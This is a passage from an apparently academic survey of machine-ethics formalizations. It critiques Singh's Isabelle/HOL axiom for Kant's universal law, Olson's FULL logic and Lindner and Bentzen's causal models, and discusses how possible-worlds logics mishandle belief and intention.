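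Kornai, Bukatin and Zombori (2023), in *Safety without alignment*, regard the formal proof as accomplished and propose building on it. They would train systems that combine neural networks with theorem provers, inside a sandbox where the systems can only prove theorems. The tasks would progress from manipulating formulas through word problems and ordinary mathematics to moral reasoning. They say that much of this is still a research plan. They expect a "safety dividend", meaning that more rational systems would also be safer.

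That depends on the axioms the systems reason from. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller planned to put their encoding into virtual agents and study the agents' behavior. With Goodness 3 as published, a better reasoner would be more likely to prove that it has a claim right to poison Ruth, and Isabelle would accept the proof.

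## Kant's universal law test in two formal languages

Immanuel Kant, like Gewirth, tried to derive duties from what a rational agent can consistently accept, but he tested one maxim at a time. A maxim is the principle that someone acts on. It states an act, its purpose and sometimes the circumstances, as in "when I am short of money, I will get some by falsely promising to repay it". Kant's formula of universal law, published in 1785, forbids acting on a maxim unless you can also will that everyone act on it.

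Kant's formula attracts programmers because it mentions no particular kind of act. Someone who gives a robot the rule "do not harm people" has to add an exception for surgeons, and then many more. In theory, a robot that could apply the formula would need only ordinary facts about the world to work out its own duties.

Powers (2006), in *Prospects for a Kantian Machine*, considered programming Kant's universal law test as a plain consistency check, as commonsense reasoning, or as something like the revision of a set of beliefs. The commonsense version uses a nonmonotonic logic, in which new information can cancel an earlier conclusion. *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics* (2020) explains that such a logic can represent the conditions that defeat a maxim. Powers (2005), in *Deontological Machine Ethics*, warned that a plain consistency check might be vacuous because it would forbid only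 maxims that obviously contradict themselves. False promising is not one of these, since people do it successfully all the time. Any contradiction has to come from the universal version of the maxim, combined with facts about how promises work.

### Three readings of "contradiction"

Kant did not make clear what kind of contradiction he meant. Korsgaard (1985), in *Kant's Formula of Universal Law*, distinguishes three readings:

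- **Logical.** If everyone acted on the maxim, the act would be impossible. If everyone short of money made false promises, nobody would accept a promise to repay, and the practice would die out.
- **Teleological.** The universal version would conflict with some natural purpose, or could not belong to a harmonious system of purposes.
- **Practical.** If everyone acted on the maxim, the act would no longer achieve its purpose. The borrower would make the promise and get no money.

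The logical reading works for acts that depend on a convention, such as promising, but not for natural acts such as killing. Korsgaard's example is a mother who, in order to sleep, kills babies that cry more than average at night. Killing would still be possible if every mother did this. The teleological reading can rule out her act, but a programmer would first have to list nature's purposes. Korsgaard defends the practical reading, on which the mother wants to be alive and asleep, but if all mothers acted as she does, her own mother might have killed her in infancy.

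Kant also held that some maxims, the usual example being never to help others, are conceivable as universal laws but impossible to will. Philosophers call this a contradiction in the will, as opposed to a contradiction in conception. Contradictions in conception lead to strict duties, such as not to make false promises, and contradictions in the will lead to wide ones, such as to help people sometimes.

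Korsgaard adds that the account of rational willing used in the test must not already contain moral ideas, or the argument is circular. The same should apply to the background facts that a designer supplies.

### Acts and purposes as variables

First-order logic can express the universal version of a single maxim, such as "everyone who needs money makes a false promise". But Kant's formula is about all maxims, so stating it requires a variable for acts and another for purposes. Different agents must be able to do the same act, so an act is a property. A purpose is a state of affairs, so it is a proposition, or a property if each agent wants something for herself. Quantifying over properties and propositions requires higher-order logic.

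A designer can avoid such quantifiers by turning the formula into a rule of inference that the program applies to one maxim at a time, much as DCEC does with obligations. Lavanya Singh used the quantifiers and Taylor Olson used a rule of inference, but both adopted the practical reading.

### Singh's axiom

Singh (2022), in *Automated Kantian Ethics*, added the formula of universal law as an axiom to the Isabelle embedding of the Carmo–Jones logic, in about 100 lines of code. A maxim *M* is a triple (*C*, *A*, *G*) of circumstances, act and goal. *C* and *G* are propositions, of type *w* → *o*. The act *A* has type *i* → *w* → *o*, so applying it to an agent gives the proposition that the agent performs it. The main definitions, each evaluated at a world, are:

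- **Willing.** Agent *s* wills *M* if *C* → *A* *s*. Whenever the circumstances hold, *s* performs the act.
- **Effectiveness.** *M* is effective for *s* if *s* wills *M* ↔ *G*. The goal comes about exactly when *s* wills the maxim.
- **Universalizability.** *M* is not universalizable for *s* if, at every world where everyone wills *M*, it is not effective for *s*.

The axiom is then that any maxim *M* is prohibited for any agent *s* if *M* is well-formed and not universalizable for *s*.

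In a world where everyone wills *M*, the agent *s* wills it too, so *M* is effective there exactly if the goal *G* is true. A maxim therefore fails the test if there is no world where everyone acts on it and the goal comes about.

Singh's first application is lying. The proof assumes that the liar's goal requires someone to believe a false statement, and that nobody believes a false statement if everyone utters it:

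1. Everyone acts on the maxim. Assumption.
2. Everyone utters the false statement. From 1, since the circumstances hold.
3. Nobody believes it. From 2, by the assumption about trust.
4. The goal does not come about. From 3, since it requires belief.
5. The maxim is not universalizable, so lying is prohibited. From 1 to 4, by the axiom.

Critics of Kant object that his test would also forbid jokes. Singh follows Korsgaard's answer, which is that a joke aims at amusement and succeeds even if nobody believes it. The other worked dilemma is the murderer at the door, who asks where his intended victim is. The objection here is that if everyone lied to murderers, murderers would ignore the answers and lying would protect nobody. Korsgaard replies that the murderer is hiding his plans and expects you not to know them, so he would still believe you. Singh used Isabelle to prove that joking and lying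 to this murderer are both permissible.

Singh also ran eight tests on three versions of Kantian ethics. The Carmo–Jones logic with no added axiom failed all eight. A version based on a 1976 formalization by Moshe Kroy, in which whatever is permissible for one person is permissible for everyone, passed two, because it was stronger than the base logic and its obligations applied to all people alike. Singh's version passed all eight. The other six tests include whether a version can represent maxims, whether it prohibits both conventional and natural acts, and whether it never produces contradictory obligations.

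Another of the eight tests is that a version should prohibit any act that not everyone can perform. This requirement is doubtful. Suppose Ann's maxim is to go through a door first to hold it open for the others. Not everyone can go first, so there is no world where everyone acts on the maxim. It is therefore trivially true that the goal fails in all such worlds, and the axiom prohibits Ann's courtesy.

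### Well-formed maxims that nobody acts on

Singh found that the axiom was inconsistent if it applied to maxims such as "when I eat breakfast, I will eat breakfast in order to eat breakfast". The axiom is therefore limited to well-formed maxims, whose circumstances do not already contain the act or the goal. The published definition requires this to be true at every world:

¬(*C* → *G*) ∧ ¬(*C* → *A* *s*)

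A conditional is false only if its first part is true and its second part is false. So a maxim is well-formed for *s* only if its circumstances hold at every world, its goal never comes about and *s* never performs the act. Then *s* never wills the maxim, so there is no world where everyone wills it. Every well-formed maxim therefore counts as not universalizable, and the axiom prohibits them all.

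Singh's own output contains an example. Singh used Nitpick to show that the axiom adds something to the Carmo–Jones logic, and Nitpick found a model in which a maxim violates the axiom. The model has one world, where the circumstances are true and the act and the goal are both false.

The two permissibility results are therefore unreliable. The theorem about joking assumes that the joker's maxim is well-formed. The maxim is then prohibited by the axiom, yet the theorem concludes that it is permissible. If "permissible" excludes "prohibited", the assumptions contradict the axiom, and one could prove anything from the two together. The theorem about the murderer has the same problem. Its proof uses only the assumptions that the murderer's maxim is well-formed and that he is at the door, and Singh notes that it does not need the assumptions about who believes whom.

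The result about lying is more reliable because its five steps do not depend on the flaw in the definition. They show that a liar's goal fails when everyone lies.

An obvious repair is to require only that the circumstances do not guarantee the act or the goal, so that at least one world has *C* without *G* and at least one has *C* without *A* *s*. But this exposes a second problem. The definition of willing does not mention the goal, so anyone who wills (*C*, *A*, *G*) also wills (*C*, *A*, *G*′) for any other goal *G*′. For example, the maxim "when Ann is in pain, give her morphine in order to square the circle" is well-formed under the repaired definition, and its goal fails however many people act on it, so it is prohibited. If prohibiting a maxim means obliging the agent not to will it in its circumstances, then giving Ann morphine to relieve her pain is also prohibited, as is every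 other act that the agent could avoid.

This problem arises easily in HOL because its quantifiers range over all goals, including ones nobody has. The solution is to add a separate relation between an agent, an act and a goal, like the one for acting on a purpose in the formalization of Gewirth's argument. The prohibition would then apply to that relation, so whether an act was prohibited would depend on the goal.

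The types of *C* and *G* also need changing, because both are propositions that do not depend on the agent. If *C* is "Karli is short of money" and *G* is "Karli gets money", then in the universal version everyone makes a false promise whenever Karli is short of money, with the goal that Karli gets money. Kant had in mind a world where each person makes a false promise when they need money, to get money for themselves. Giving *C* and *G* the same type as *A* would express this, and it is a small change in HOL.

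### Operators and rules in FULL

Olson's logic, from *Formalizing Kantian Ethics*, has the name FULL, for "formula of the universal law logic". It is a sorted modal logic, like DCEC, with three sorts: objects, agents and actions. Its main expressions are:

| Expression | Reading |
|---|---|
| Does(*a*, *b*) | Agent *a* performs action *b* |
| Causes(φ, ψ) | The act or omission φ causes ψ |
| Wills(*a*, φ) | *a* wills that φ |
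| For(φ, ψ) | The agent does φ for the purpose ψ |
| Perm(*M*), Imp(*M*), Obl(*M*) | Acting on maxim *M* is permissible, impermissible, obligatory |

A maxim is a formula that starts with "For", and the three moral operators apply only to maxims. FULL can therefore forbid an act done for one purpose and permit it for another, which Singh's definition of willing cannot do. Olson leaves circumstances out of maxims to stop people from tailoring a maxim until it passes the test.

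There are six rules for the new operators:

- **R1.** If φ causes ψ, then φ → ψ.
- **R2.** If *a* wills φ, then *a* does not will ¬φ.
- **R3.** If φ → ψ, then *a* wills ψ if *a* wills φ.
- **R4.** Willing anything has necessary conditions. In particular, whoever wills something is alive.
- **R5.** If *a* does φ for ψ, then φ is true and *a* wills ψ.
- **R6.** If *a* does φ for ψ, then φ causes ψ.

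R6 is too strong. Olson explains that a rational agent must *take* the act to be a cause of the purpose, but the formula requires the act to actually be a cause. By R5, the agent performs the act, and by R6 and R1, the purpose comes about. So in FULL, nobody acts for a purpose and fails to achieve it. Under these rules, a nurse whose patient dies despite her efforts was not acting to save him. Putting the causal claim inside a belief operator would fix this, but FULL has no such operator.

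To universalise a maxim, FULL replaces names with variables. The agent and everyone or everything named in the purpose become universal variables ("for every"). Any name that occurs only in the act becomes an existential variable ("there is"). Suppose Karli wants money to travel and considers making a false promise to her friend Jan:

*M* = For(Does(karli, falsePromise(jan)), HasMoney(karli))

Karli is the agent and appears in the purpose, while Jan appears only in the act. The universal law is therefore

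*U* = ∀*x* (Wills(*x*, HasMoney(*x*)) → ∃*y* Does(*x*, falsePromise(*y*)))

Everyone who wills to have travel money makes a false promise to somebody. This formulation avoids the difficulty with Singh's types, because each agent now aims to have money for themselves.

### The false promise

A maxim is impermissible in FULL if a contradiction follows when the agent wills both the maxim and its universal law. The proof for Karli uses three background facts:

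- **B1.** Somebody besides Karli wills to have travel money.
- **B2.** A promise to repay gets someone money only if the person they promise believes it.
- **B3.** People believe such promises only if nobody ever makes a false one.

Let *T* be the causal claim that Karli's false promise to Jan gets her the money. The proof then runs:

1. Wills(karli, *U*). Karli wills the universal law.
2. *U* → ∃*x* ∃*y* Does(*x*, falsePromise(*y*)). By B1, if the law holds, somebody makes a false promise.
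3. Wills(karli, ∃*x* ∃*y* Does(*x*, falsePromise(*y*))). From 1 and 2, by R3.
4. Wills(karli, nobody believes promises to repay). From 3 and B3, by R3.
5. Wills(karli, ¬*T*). From 4 and B2, by R3.
6. ¬Wills(karli, *T*). From 5, by R2.
7. Wills(karli, *M*). Karli wills to act on her maxim.
8. Wills(karli, *T*). From 7, by R6 and R3.
9. Contradiction, from 6 and 8.

This closely follows the practical reading. Karli wills a world where false promises do not get people money, and she also wills to get money in that world by making a false promise.

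However, Karli's maxim contradicts the background facts without the universal law, even if nobody else makes a false promise. If she acts on the maxim, she makes a false promise (R5). Nobody then believes promises to repay (B3), so her promise does not get her the money (B2). But R6 implies that it does.

The fault is in B3, under which one false promise anywhere destroys all trust. Korsgaard points out that practices survive occasional violations but not universal ones, and Olson plans to add quantifiers such as "few" and "most" for this reason. A simpler correction, which needs no new quantifiers, is to replace B3 with the claim that people believe promises to repay only if *U* is false, meaning that not everyone who wants money makes false promises. Line 4 then follows directly from line 1, B1 is no longer needed, and Karli's maxim is consistent with the facts until she universalises it.

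### Murder and refusing help

In the second example, Karli murders the other candidate for a job to be hired over her and keep the job securely. Since her purpose involves both the rival and the job, the universal law is that whoever wills to be hired over somebody for a job murders that person. Olson assumes that somebody wills to be hired over Karli, so under this law that person murders her. Olson also assumes that murdering a rival secures you a job only if nobody murders you. Karli therefore wills both that her plan works and that it does not.

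This proof does use the universal law, but it depends on how the purpose is worded. If the purpose were only "Karli keeps the job securely", Jan's name would occur only in the act and would be replaced by an existentially quantified variable. The universal law would then be that everyone who wants a secure job murders *somebody*. It would not follow that anyone murders Karli, so the contradiction would disappear and FULL would permit the murder.

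In the third example, Karli wants leisure, so she never helps anyone. Olson assumes that everyone wants leisure and that nobody can live without help from others. Under the universal law nobody helps Karli, so she wills that she is not alive. But by R5 and R4, acting on any maxim requires her to be alive, so she also wills that she is alive.

FULL defines a maxim as obligatory if omitting the act for the same purpose is impermissible. Karli therefore ought to help somebody *in order to have leisure*, which is a strange motive to require, and helping people usually takes up leisure. If the background facts include that helping somebody will not give Karli leisure, R6 makes the maxim of helping for that purpose impermissible, so the same maxim is both obligatory and impermissible.

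Olson uses the different contradictions to separate strict duties from wide ones. Karli wills conflicting claims about whether her act works in the first two cases and about a precondition of willing in the third. Each formal definition applies to a maxim if the corresponding pair of claims follows from the agent's willing both the maxim and the law. But everything follows from a contradiction, so both definitions apply to every impermissible maxim. A program could still report which contradiction its proof reached first, although another proof for the same maxim might reach the other one first.

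### Everything true is willed

Rule R3 is the most serious problem. Modal logics often have a similar rule that if φ → ψ is a theorem, whoever wills φ wills ψ. But Olson's proofs apply R3 to conditionals that just happen to be true. In line 2 above, for example, the conditional depends on B1, the fact that somebody else wants travel money.

In classical logic, a conditional is true whenever its second part is true. Suppose that agent *a* wills something, φ, and that ψ is any truth whatsoever:

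1. Wills(*a*, φ). Assumption.
2. ψ. Assumption.
3. φ → ψ. From 2.
4. Wills(*a*, ψ). From 1 and 3, by R3.

So anyone who wills anything wills everything that is true. Suppose that *a* wills χ and that χ is false. Then ¬χ is true, so *a* also wills ¬χ, which R2 forbids. Together, the two rules therefore imply that anyone who wills anything wills exactly what is true. If Karli wills to have travel money, for example, she already has it. Nobody can will something that is not yet true, even though purposes are meant to be about such things.

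The collapse also affects the moral verdicts. Suppose Karli walks to work for exercise, and the background facts include that Ann also wants exercise but gets it by swimming. The universal law that everyone who wants exercise walks to work is then false, so Karli wills that it is false. She cannot also will that it is true, so her walk is impermissible. In general, a maxim fails if the robot knows of one person who pursues the same purpose in a different way.

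### Two ways to limit R3

The first remedy is to apply R3 only to conditionals that are theorems of logic. This prevents the collapse, because "if Karli wills money, then it is raining" is not a theorem even when it is raining. But it also blocks all three of Olson's proofs. It is not a theorem that people distrust promises when everyone breaks them, so Karli can will the universal law without willing that her promise fails. Without a contradiction, FULL's rule for permissibility makes false promising, murder and never helping anyone permissible, which is the vacuity that Powers warned about.

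The second remedy is to mark some background facts as laws that hold in every world an agent could will, and to let R3 use those as well. An operator □ could mark them, and R3 would then require □(φ → ψ). Agents would will all the laws but not every fact, so being willed would no longer be the same as being true.

With this change, the false-promise proof works. B2 and the corrected version of B3 are general claims about how trust works, so treating them as laws is reasonable. Together they prove that the universal law makes Karli's promise ineffective.

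The other two proofs still fail because each also uses a fact that is not a law. The murder proof uses the fact that somebody wills to be hired over Karli, and the proof about refusing help uses the fact that everyone wants leisure. Olson defends using the first by arguing that Karli can never be certain she has no rivals. That gives her a reason to consider a world with a rival, but it does not make rivals necessary.

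A designer could let Karli carry chosen facts into the imagined world by specifying that she wills the universal law and the existence of a rival together. Both must go inside a single "Wills", because FULL has no rule for combining two things an agent wills separately. The proof about murder would then work without requiring her to will every truth. The proof about refusing help would work the same way, with the general desire for leisure as the added fact.

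But somebody has to choose which facts to keep when imagining the universal law. Karli should keep the fact that she has a rival, but not the fact that Jan trusts her, since the test is meant to find out whether that trust would survive. The revised calculus for double effect also leaves this choice open in its rule for counterfactuals. Moral judgement is likely to influence the choice, which would make the test circular in the way Korsgaard described.

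### Permission without a proof

FULL permits whatever it cannot show to be contradictory. Let Γ be the background facts. The rule is

Γ ⊢ Perm(*M*) if and only if Γ, Wills(*a*, *U*) ∧ Wills(*a*, *M*) ⊬ ⊥

where ⊥ is a contradiction, *M* is agent *a*'s maxim and *U* is its universal law. There is also a default assumption that whatever FULL cannot prove permissible is not permissible.

The rule permits a robot that knows nothing about trust to promise falsely, because the robot cannot derive a contradiction from false promising. It loses this permission when it learns how trust works. In an ordinary proof system, however, the old permission would remain provable, so after learning B2 and B3 the robot could prove both that the act is permissible and that it is not. FULL therefore needs a nonmonotonic logic of the kind Powers discussed, but Olson presents it as natural deduction, the standard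 system of step-by-step proof.

The right-hand side of the rule is also hard to check. A prover can show that a maxim is impermissible by finding a contradiction, but if there is none, it may search forever. Model finders cannot yet help, because FULL, like DCEC, has rules of proof but no models. A robot that treated a time-out as permission might murder a colleague because its prover had not found the contradiction in time.

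The rule also refers to what the whole system can prove, including conclusions about permissibility. Suppose Γ says that Karli is a rebel who never wills to act on this maxim if it is permissible, and the maxim is otherwise harmless. If the maxim is permissible, then assuming that she wills to act on it leads to a contradiction, so it is not permissible. If it is not permissible, no contradiction arises, so it is permissible, and the rule gives no consistent answer. The simplest fix is to keep facts about permissibility out of Γ.

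Singh's axiom avoids these difficulties because it prohibits maxims that fail the test but does not imply that those that pass are permissible. Each permission therefore needs a separate argument. If Nitpick finds a model where joking is not prohibited, this shows that the prohibition does not follow, but not that joking is permissible.

### The surgeon and the killer

To show why purposes matter, Olson compares two people who cut Jan with a knife. One is a killer who wants her job, and the other is a surgeon saving her life with her consent. A rule against harm treats them alike unless somebody adds an exception. FULL is supposed to forbid the killer's act and permit the surgeon's, since cutting a willing patient would still save her life if everyone did it.

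Olson does not write out the surgeon's maxim formally. Doing so gives a less reassuring result:

For(Does(karli, cut(jan)), Saved(jan))

Jan's name occurs in the purpose, so the universal law is

∀*x* ∀*y* (Wills(*x*, Saved(*y*)) → Does(*x*, cut(*y*)))

Under the universalized maxim, everyone who wills that a patient's life be saved cuts that patient, including her children, her friends and the hospital chaplain. If the robot knows that Jan has a brother who wants her to live, and that surgery fails when untrained people join in, the surgeon's maxim leads to a contradiction and FULL forbids the operation.

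The maxim needs a condition, such as "when I am a trained surgeon and the patient consents". Singh's triples have a place for such circumstances, but this also allows the maxim "when my name is John Doe, I will lie to get easy money". Everyone could act on that maxim without weakening trust in promises, because few people have that name. Singh acknowledges the problem and leaves the question of which circumstances are morally relevant to future work. A designer could also write the condition into the action by replacing "cut" with "operate on a consenting patient", but then the verdict depends on how the designer describes the act.

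### Treating persons as ends

Kant's second formulation of the same principle forbids using people merely as means. *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative* (Lindner and Bentzen, 2018) implements it with causal models in the HERA library. A model lists the possible actions, their consequences and the equations that connect them. It also records the goals of each action and which people each event affects, positively or negatively.

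An action treats a person as an end if some goal of the action affects them positively and none affects them negatively. It treats a person as a means if it brings about an event that affects them and is needed for a goal. An action is permissible if everyone it treats as a means is also treated as an end.

Suppose Bob gives Alice flowers only because Celia will be happy to see Alice happy. The action is impermissible, even if all three are pleased, because Alice's happiness is a means and not a goal. It becomes permissible if Bob also makes Alice's happiness a goal. Amputating Bob's leg to save his life is permissible even though the harm is a means, because he also benefits from the goal. The published conditions for double effect do not handle cases like the amputation well.

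The definition also forbids Bob from borrowing money from Alice with no intention of repaying it, since his goal of keeping the money harms her. This verdict requires no facts about trust. But the definition allows Bob to ignore Alice while she drowns, because he is not using her for anything. Lindner and Bentzen therefore add a principle for wide duties, which requires choosing, from the permissible actions, one whose goals benefit the most people. They found no satisfactory treatment of Kant's example of a man who neglects his talents.

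Every verdict depends on the table of who is affected and how. Bob may not kill himself to escape pain, for instance, because the table does not list death as a benefit to him. If it did, the same definitions would permit suicide, so the moral disagreement is about whether death should be listed as a benefit.

### Names, functions and finite lists

The causal models are the easiest of the three to run. They have finitely many variables, so "some goal" and "every person" abbreviate long propositional formulas, and HERA always reaches an answer. But a new person or a new goal requires a new model, and the definitions include no test of what would happen if everyone acted the same way.

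FULL is the most natural language for writing down an individual maxim, because "For" keeps the act and its purpose together and the moral operators apply to the pair. But its formula of universal law is a rule of inference, like DCEC's rule for obligations, so Karli cannot doubt it or discuss whether Jan accepts it. The substitution also depends on how the program names Jan. If Jan is Karli's mother and the program records the act as falsePromise(mother(karli)), the universal law is that everyone who wants money makes a false promise to their own mother. If it records the act as falsePromise(jan), the law is that everyone who wants money makes a false promise to somebody.

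In HOL the formula of universal law is a sentence, so an agent can believe or reject it, and a designer can test it. A prover could have shown from Singh's definitions that no well-formed maxim is universalizable. HOL also needs no substitution of names, because an act is a function that applies to any agent. But the function does not record how somebody described the act. Diekmann (2023) accepts this in another HOL version of the categorical imperative, in *Einführung in Mathematische Modellierung mit Isabelle/HOL am Beispiel Philosophie*. There, two acts with the same measurable results are the same act, and Diekmann admits that Kant would probably have disagreed.

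## When two descriptions of one act count as the same content

In the Greek legend, Oedipus marries Jocasta without knowing that she is his mother. He intends to marry Jocasta but does not intend to marry his mother, even though both descriptions refer to the same wedding, with the same measurable results. Smith (2012), discussing whether Oedipus intended to kill his father, suggests that the content an agent would use to express an intention is part of what makes it that intention. A program that judges Oedipus must therefore determine when two descriptions of an act have the same content.

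### Swapping names

There is also a sense in which Oedipus does intend to marry his mother. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Intensional Transitive Verbs* has a similar example, "Oedipus is seeking a member of his family", which can be true because he is looking for Jocasta, even if he doesn't know they are related. Rapaport marks the difference with the words "of" and "that". Ralph sees the janitor stealing government documents and doesn't know that the janitor has just won the lottery. Ralph believes *of* the lottery winner that he is a spy, but does not believe *that* the lottery winner is a spy.

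A moral agent has uses for both kinds of report. Anyone who wanted to stop the wedding would need to know that the bride was Oedipus's mother. Anyone deciding how much to blame him would need to know that he did not think of her that way. HOL can express both, with *v* as the actual world:

- **He intends to marry his mother.** Intends Oedipus (λ*u*. Marries Oedipus (mother Oedipus *u*) *u*) *v*. This is false, because in the worlds that fit his intentions his mother is Merope, the queen who brought him up.
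- **His mother is someone he intends to marry.** ∃*x* (*x* = mother Oedipus *v* ∧ Intends Oedipus (λ*u*. Marries Oedipus *x* *u*) *v*). This is true.

The formulas differ only because "mother" has type *i* → *w* → *i*, so that who someone's mother is can vary between worlds. If a designer gave it the simpler type *i* → *i* and stored Jocasta = mother Oedipus, the two terms would be interchangeable everywhere in HOL, including inside "intends", and the mistake about the knife would return.

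Paracetamol and acetaminophen are two names for one drug. If a program stores the names as two constants of type *i* and adds that they are identical, it will infer that a nurse who knows she gave a patient paracetamol also knows she gave him acetaminophen. The program then cannot represent a nurse who gives a second dose because she doesn't realize the drugs are the same. SNePS, the system in which Rapaport represents beliefs, gives each name its own node and links the two with a statement that they stand for the same thing. Separate rules determine which facts carry over from one node to the other, so one name can replace the other inside a belief only if a designer has allowed it.

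*Formalizing Kantian Ethics* raises a different difficulty. It points out that "Karli destroys a collection of cells" is a true description of Karli's murdering Jan, and that FULL might permit her maxim under that description. FULL would permit it, because everyone who wants a job can destroy some cells without harming Karli, for instance by scratching an arm. The two descriptions are not equivalent, since one can destroy cells without murdering anyone, so HOL already treats them as different acts. The formalization still lacks a reason to test the maxim under one description rather than the other, and a finer theory of content would not supply one.

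### Swapping equivalent sentences

*Hyperintensional Logic* calls contexts "hyperintensional" if they do not respect logical equivalence. Belief seems to be such a context, since a person may believe something without believing something else logically equivalent to it. This cannot happen if propositions are sets of worlds, because equivalent sentences then express the same proposition.

In HOL the argument takes three lines:

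1. ∀*u* (φ *u* ↔ ψ *u*). The two contents are equivalent.
2. φ = ψ. From 1, since functions with the same values are identical.
3. Believes *a* φ = Believes *a* ψ. From 2, by the identity rule.

The proof uses no axiom about belief, so weakening the belief operator does not help. The same is true of "intends" and "ought", even if a designer represents them with an arbitrary set of propositions, as the Carmo–Jones logic does for obligation.

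Careless background axioms make the effect stronger. Suppose a hospital puts red labels on penicillin and nothing else, and the designer states this as a rule that holds at every world. "The bottle has a red label" and "the bottle contains penicillin" are then the same proposition, so the logic implies that a new nurse who sees the label believes the bottle contains penicillin, even if nobody has told her what the colours mean. The designer should have stated the rule only as a fact about the actual world.

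The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on hyperintensionality describes how possible worlds became the standard tool for studying belief, knowledge and meaning in the later twentieth century. Their success partly explains why designers of moral agents start with them. The coarseness of possible worlds matters more for some attitudes than for others.

### A nurse's arithmetic

If an agent believes whatever is true at all the worlds that fit its beliefs, it believes every consequence of its beliefs, including every equivalent. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Russell-Myhill Paradox* gives an equivalent of *p* that few people would recognise: ¬(*p* ∧ ¬*q*) → ¬(*q* → ¬*p*). Nobody is likely to blame a nurse for missing this equivalence, but arithmetic is a more serious case.

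Suppose a nurse knows that a child weighs 14 kilograms and ought to receive 15 milligrams of a drug per kilogram. She misplaces the decimal point and gives 2,100 milligrams instead of 210. Since 15 × 14 is 210 in every possible world, the program counts her as already believing that the child ought to receive 210 milligrams. It therefore concludes that she knowingly gave ten times the right dose, and treats a slip as something close to an assault. She also believes that the right dose is 2,100 milligrams, so no possible world fits all her beliefs, and the program concludes that she believes everything.

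Defenders of closure reply that the logic describes ideal agents, as Rapaport does about one of his own rules. John might believe that the editor of a journal is rich and that he himself is the editor, and still fail to conclude that he is rich. Rapaport treats such failures as a matter of performance and leaves them out of the logic. *Formalizing Kantian Ethics* similarly defends closing the will under entailment by arguing that an agent who is committed to something, and aware of what it entails, is committed to that too. FULL's rule R3, however, does not require the agent to be aware of the entailment.

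The reply is reasonable for a robot's own beliefs, since a robot that has the child's weight and the dose per kilogram should work out the rest. It does not help with the nurse, whose actual beliefs determine what she needs to be told and how much she is to blame. Rapaport describes a model by Kurt Konolige in which each agent has its own inference rules, and a system that reasons about an agent uses that agent's rules. If someone had written down the rules that tired nurses follow, a robot that is good at multiplication could still predict that a tired nurse would get it wrong.

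### The letter and the fire

In 1941 the Danish legal philosopher Alf Ross published the best-known example of the step from O*p* to O(*p* or *q*): if you ought to post a letter, you ought to post it or burn it. The usual defence of this step, as with the robot that ought to respect a refusal or sedate the patient, is that burning the letter still violates the original duty.

That defence is less convincing for what an agent should say than for what it should do. If a robot told a porter "you ought to post this letter or burn it", it would have proved the sentence but would still mislead the porter, since people hear "or" in such sentences as offering a choice. The problem is worse for permission, because in standard deontic logic "you may post it" implies "you may post it or burn it". Defenders attribute this to the rules of conversation, which require speakers to give the most informative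 statement they can. A designer who accepts their answer has to build those rules into the part of the robot that talks.

Closure has another consequence for obligation, and this one is clearly harmful. Suppose a nurse ought to treat a man whom the robot has injured. In every world where she treats him for that injury, the robot has injured him. By closure, it ought to be that the robot injured him, and if it also ought to be that the robot injured nobody, axiom D gives a contradiction. Conditional obligation solves this problem because the nurse ought to treat the man *given* that the robot has injured him. It does not solve the problem of Ross's letter, because in system E whatever is true in all the best worlds is obligatory, including every "or" statement that is true in all of them.

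### Means, effects and hangovers

Intention is the hardest of the three, because people must intend some consequences of what they intend and need not intend others. Beddor and Goldstein, in *A Question-Sensitive Theory of Intention*, collect examples on both sides:

| The agent intends to | Further content | Must the agent intend it too? |
|---|---|---|
| Ski at Zermatt and Chamonix | Ski at Chamonix | Yes |
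| Avoid war with France (William III) | Avoid nuclear war with France | No, he has no concept of nuclear war |
| Arrest whoever committed the murder | That there was a murder | No, it is outside the agent's control |
| Cook a feast | Go to the shop first | Yes, it is a believed means |
| Get drunk | Have a hangover | No, it is a believed effect |

Sets of worlds alone cannot distinguish intended means from expected side effects. Rao and Georgeff use separate sets for belief and intention, so a patient can intend to have a tooth out without intending the pain she expects. But she can also intend to have it out without intending to go to the dentist, which she believes is necessary. If every world that fits her intentions must also fit her beliefs, she intends to go to the dentist, as she should, but she also intends the pain and everything else she believes, even that Rome fell in 476.

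Beddor and Goldstein keep the stricter requirement and add another condition. An agent divides the worlds into cells, one for each option under consideration, and can intend *p* only if *p* is a union of cells. Carol, who is planning to get drunk, has four options, depending on whether she buys alcohol and whether she drinks. "Carol buys alcohol" is a union of two cells, but "Carol has a hangover" is not a union of any, because the cells where she drinks contain some worlds with a hangover and some without. The cells therefore have to include worlds that Carol herself rules out, where she drinks and wakes up feeling well. Beddor and Goldstein also require an agent who considers an end to consider whatever the agent believes is a necessary means to it.

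The theory would be easy to embed in HOL. Let Con *a* *w* *v* mean that world *v* fits what *a* intends at *w*, and let Same *a* *w* *u* *v* mean that *u* and *v* are in the same cell of *a*'s options at *w*. Then "*a* intends that *p*" is

λ*w*. ∀*v* (Con *a* *w* *v* → *p* *v*) ∧ ∀*u* ∀*v* (Same *a* *w* *u* *v* → (*p* *u* ↔ *p* *v*))

This would supply the rule about means that DCEC's trolley cases lack. If an agent pushed P3 onto the track, whether it also intended his death would depend on how it divided its options.

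Whether an agent intends a side effect can depend on whether it thought about that effect, which is awkward for a moral agent. Beddor and Goldstein consider a reflective drinker who thinks about the hangover before deciding to drink anyway. If her options include the hangover, she counts as intending it. By the same reasoning, a conscientious robot that considered the side effects of a drug would intend them, while a careless robot that never thought about them would not. Beddor and Goldstein suggest dropping from the options anything that the agent does not expect to help satisfy its desires. The robot then intends the relief the drug brings and not the nausea it causes, but only if the program represents what the robot wants and what it believes about causes.

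A mild form of Ross's inference also holds. If Ann considers posting the letter and burning it as separate options, and decides to post it, she also intends to post or burn it, because "post or burn" is a union of her options.

### Too many duties

Giving propositions the structure of sentences would account for these examples, but Russell, who held a view of this kind, discovered a flaw in it in 1902. On such a view, two sentences express the same proposition only if they have the same form and their corresponding parts stand for the same things. The nurse could then believe that the dose is 15 × 14 milligrams without believing that it is 210.

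Some rules have the form "Ann ought to make every *X* proposition true", where *X* is a property of propositions. If *X* is the property of being promised by Ann, the rule is that she ought to keep her promises, and if *X* is the property of being ordered by the doctor, it is that she ought to follow the doctor's orders. We write *f*(*X*) for the proposition the rule expresses. On the structured view, different properties give different propositions, so *f*(*X*) = *f*(*Y*) only if *X* = *Y*.

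Some of these propositions have the property they mention. That Ann ought to make every proposition about Ann true is itself a proposition about Ann. Others lack it: that Ann ought to keep her promises is not, normally, one of the things she promised. Let *R* be the property of being a proposition of this other kind:

*R* = λ*p*. ∃*X* (*p* = *f*(*X*) ∧ ¬*X*(*p*))

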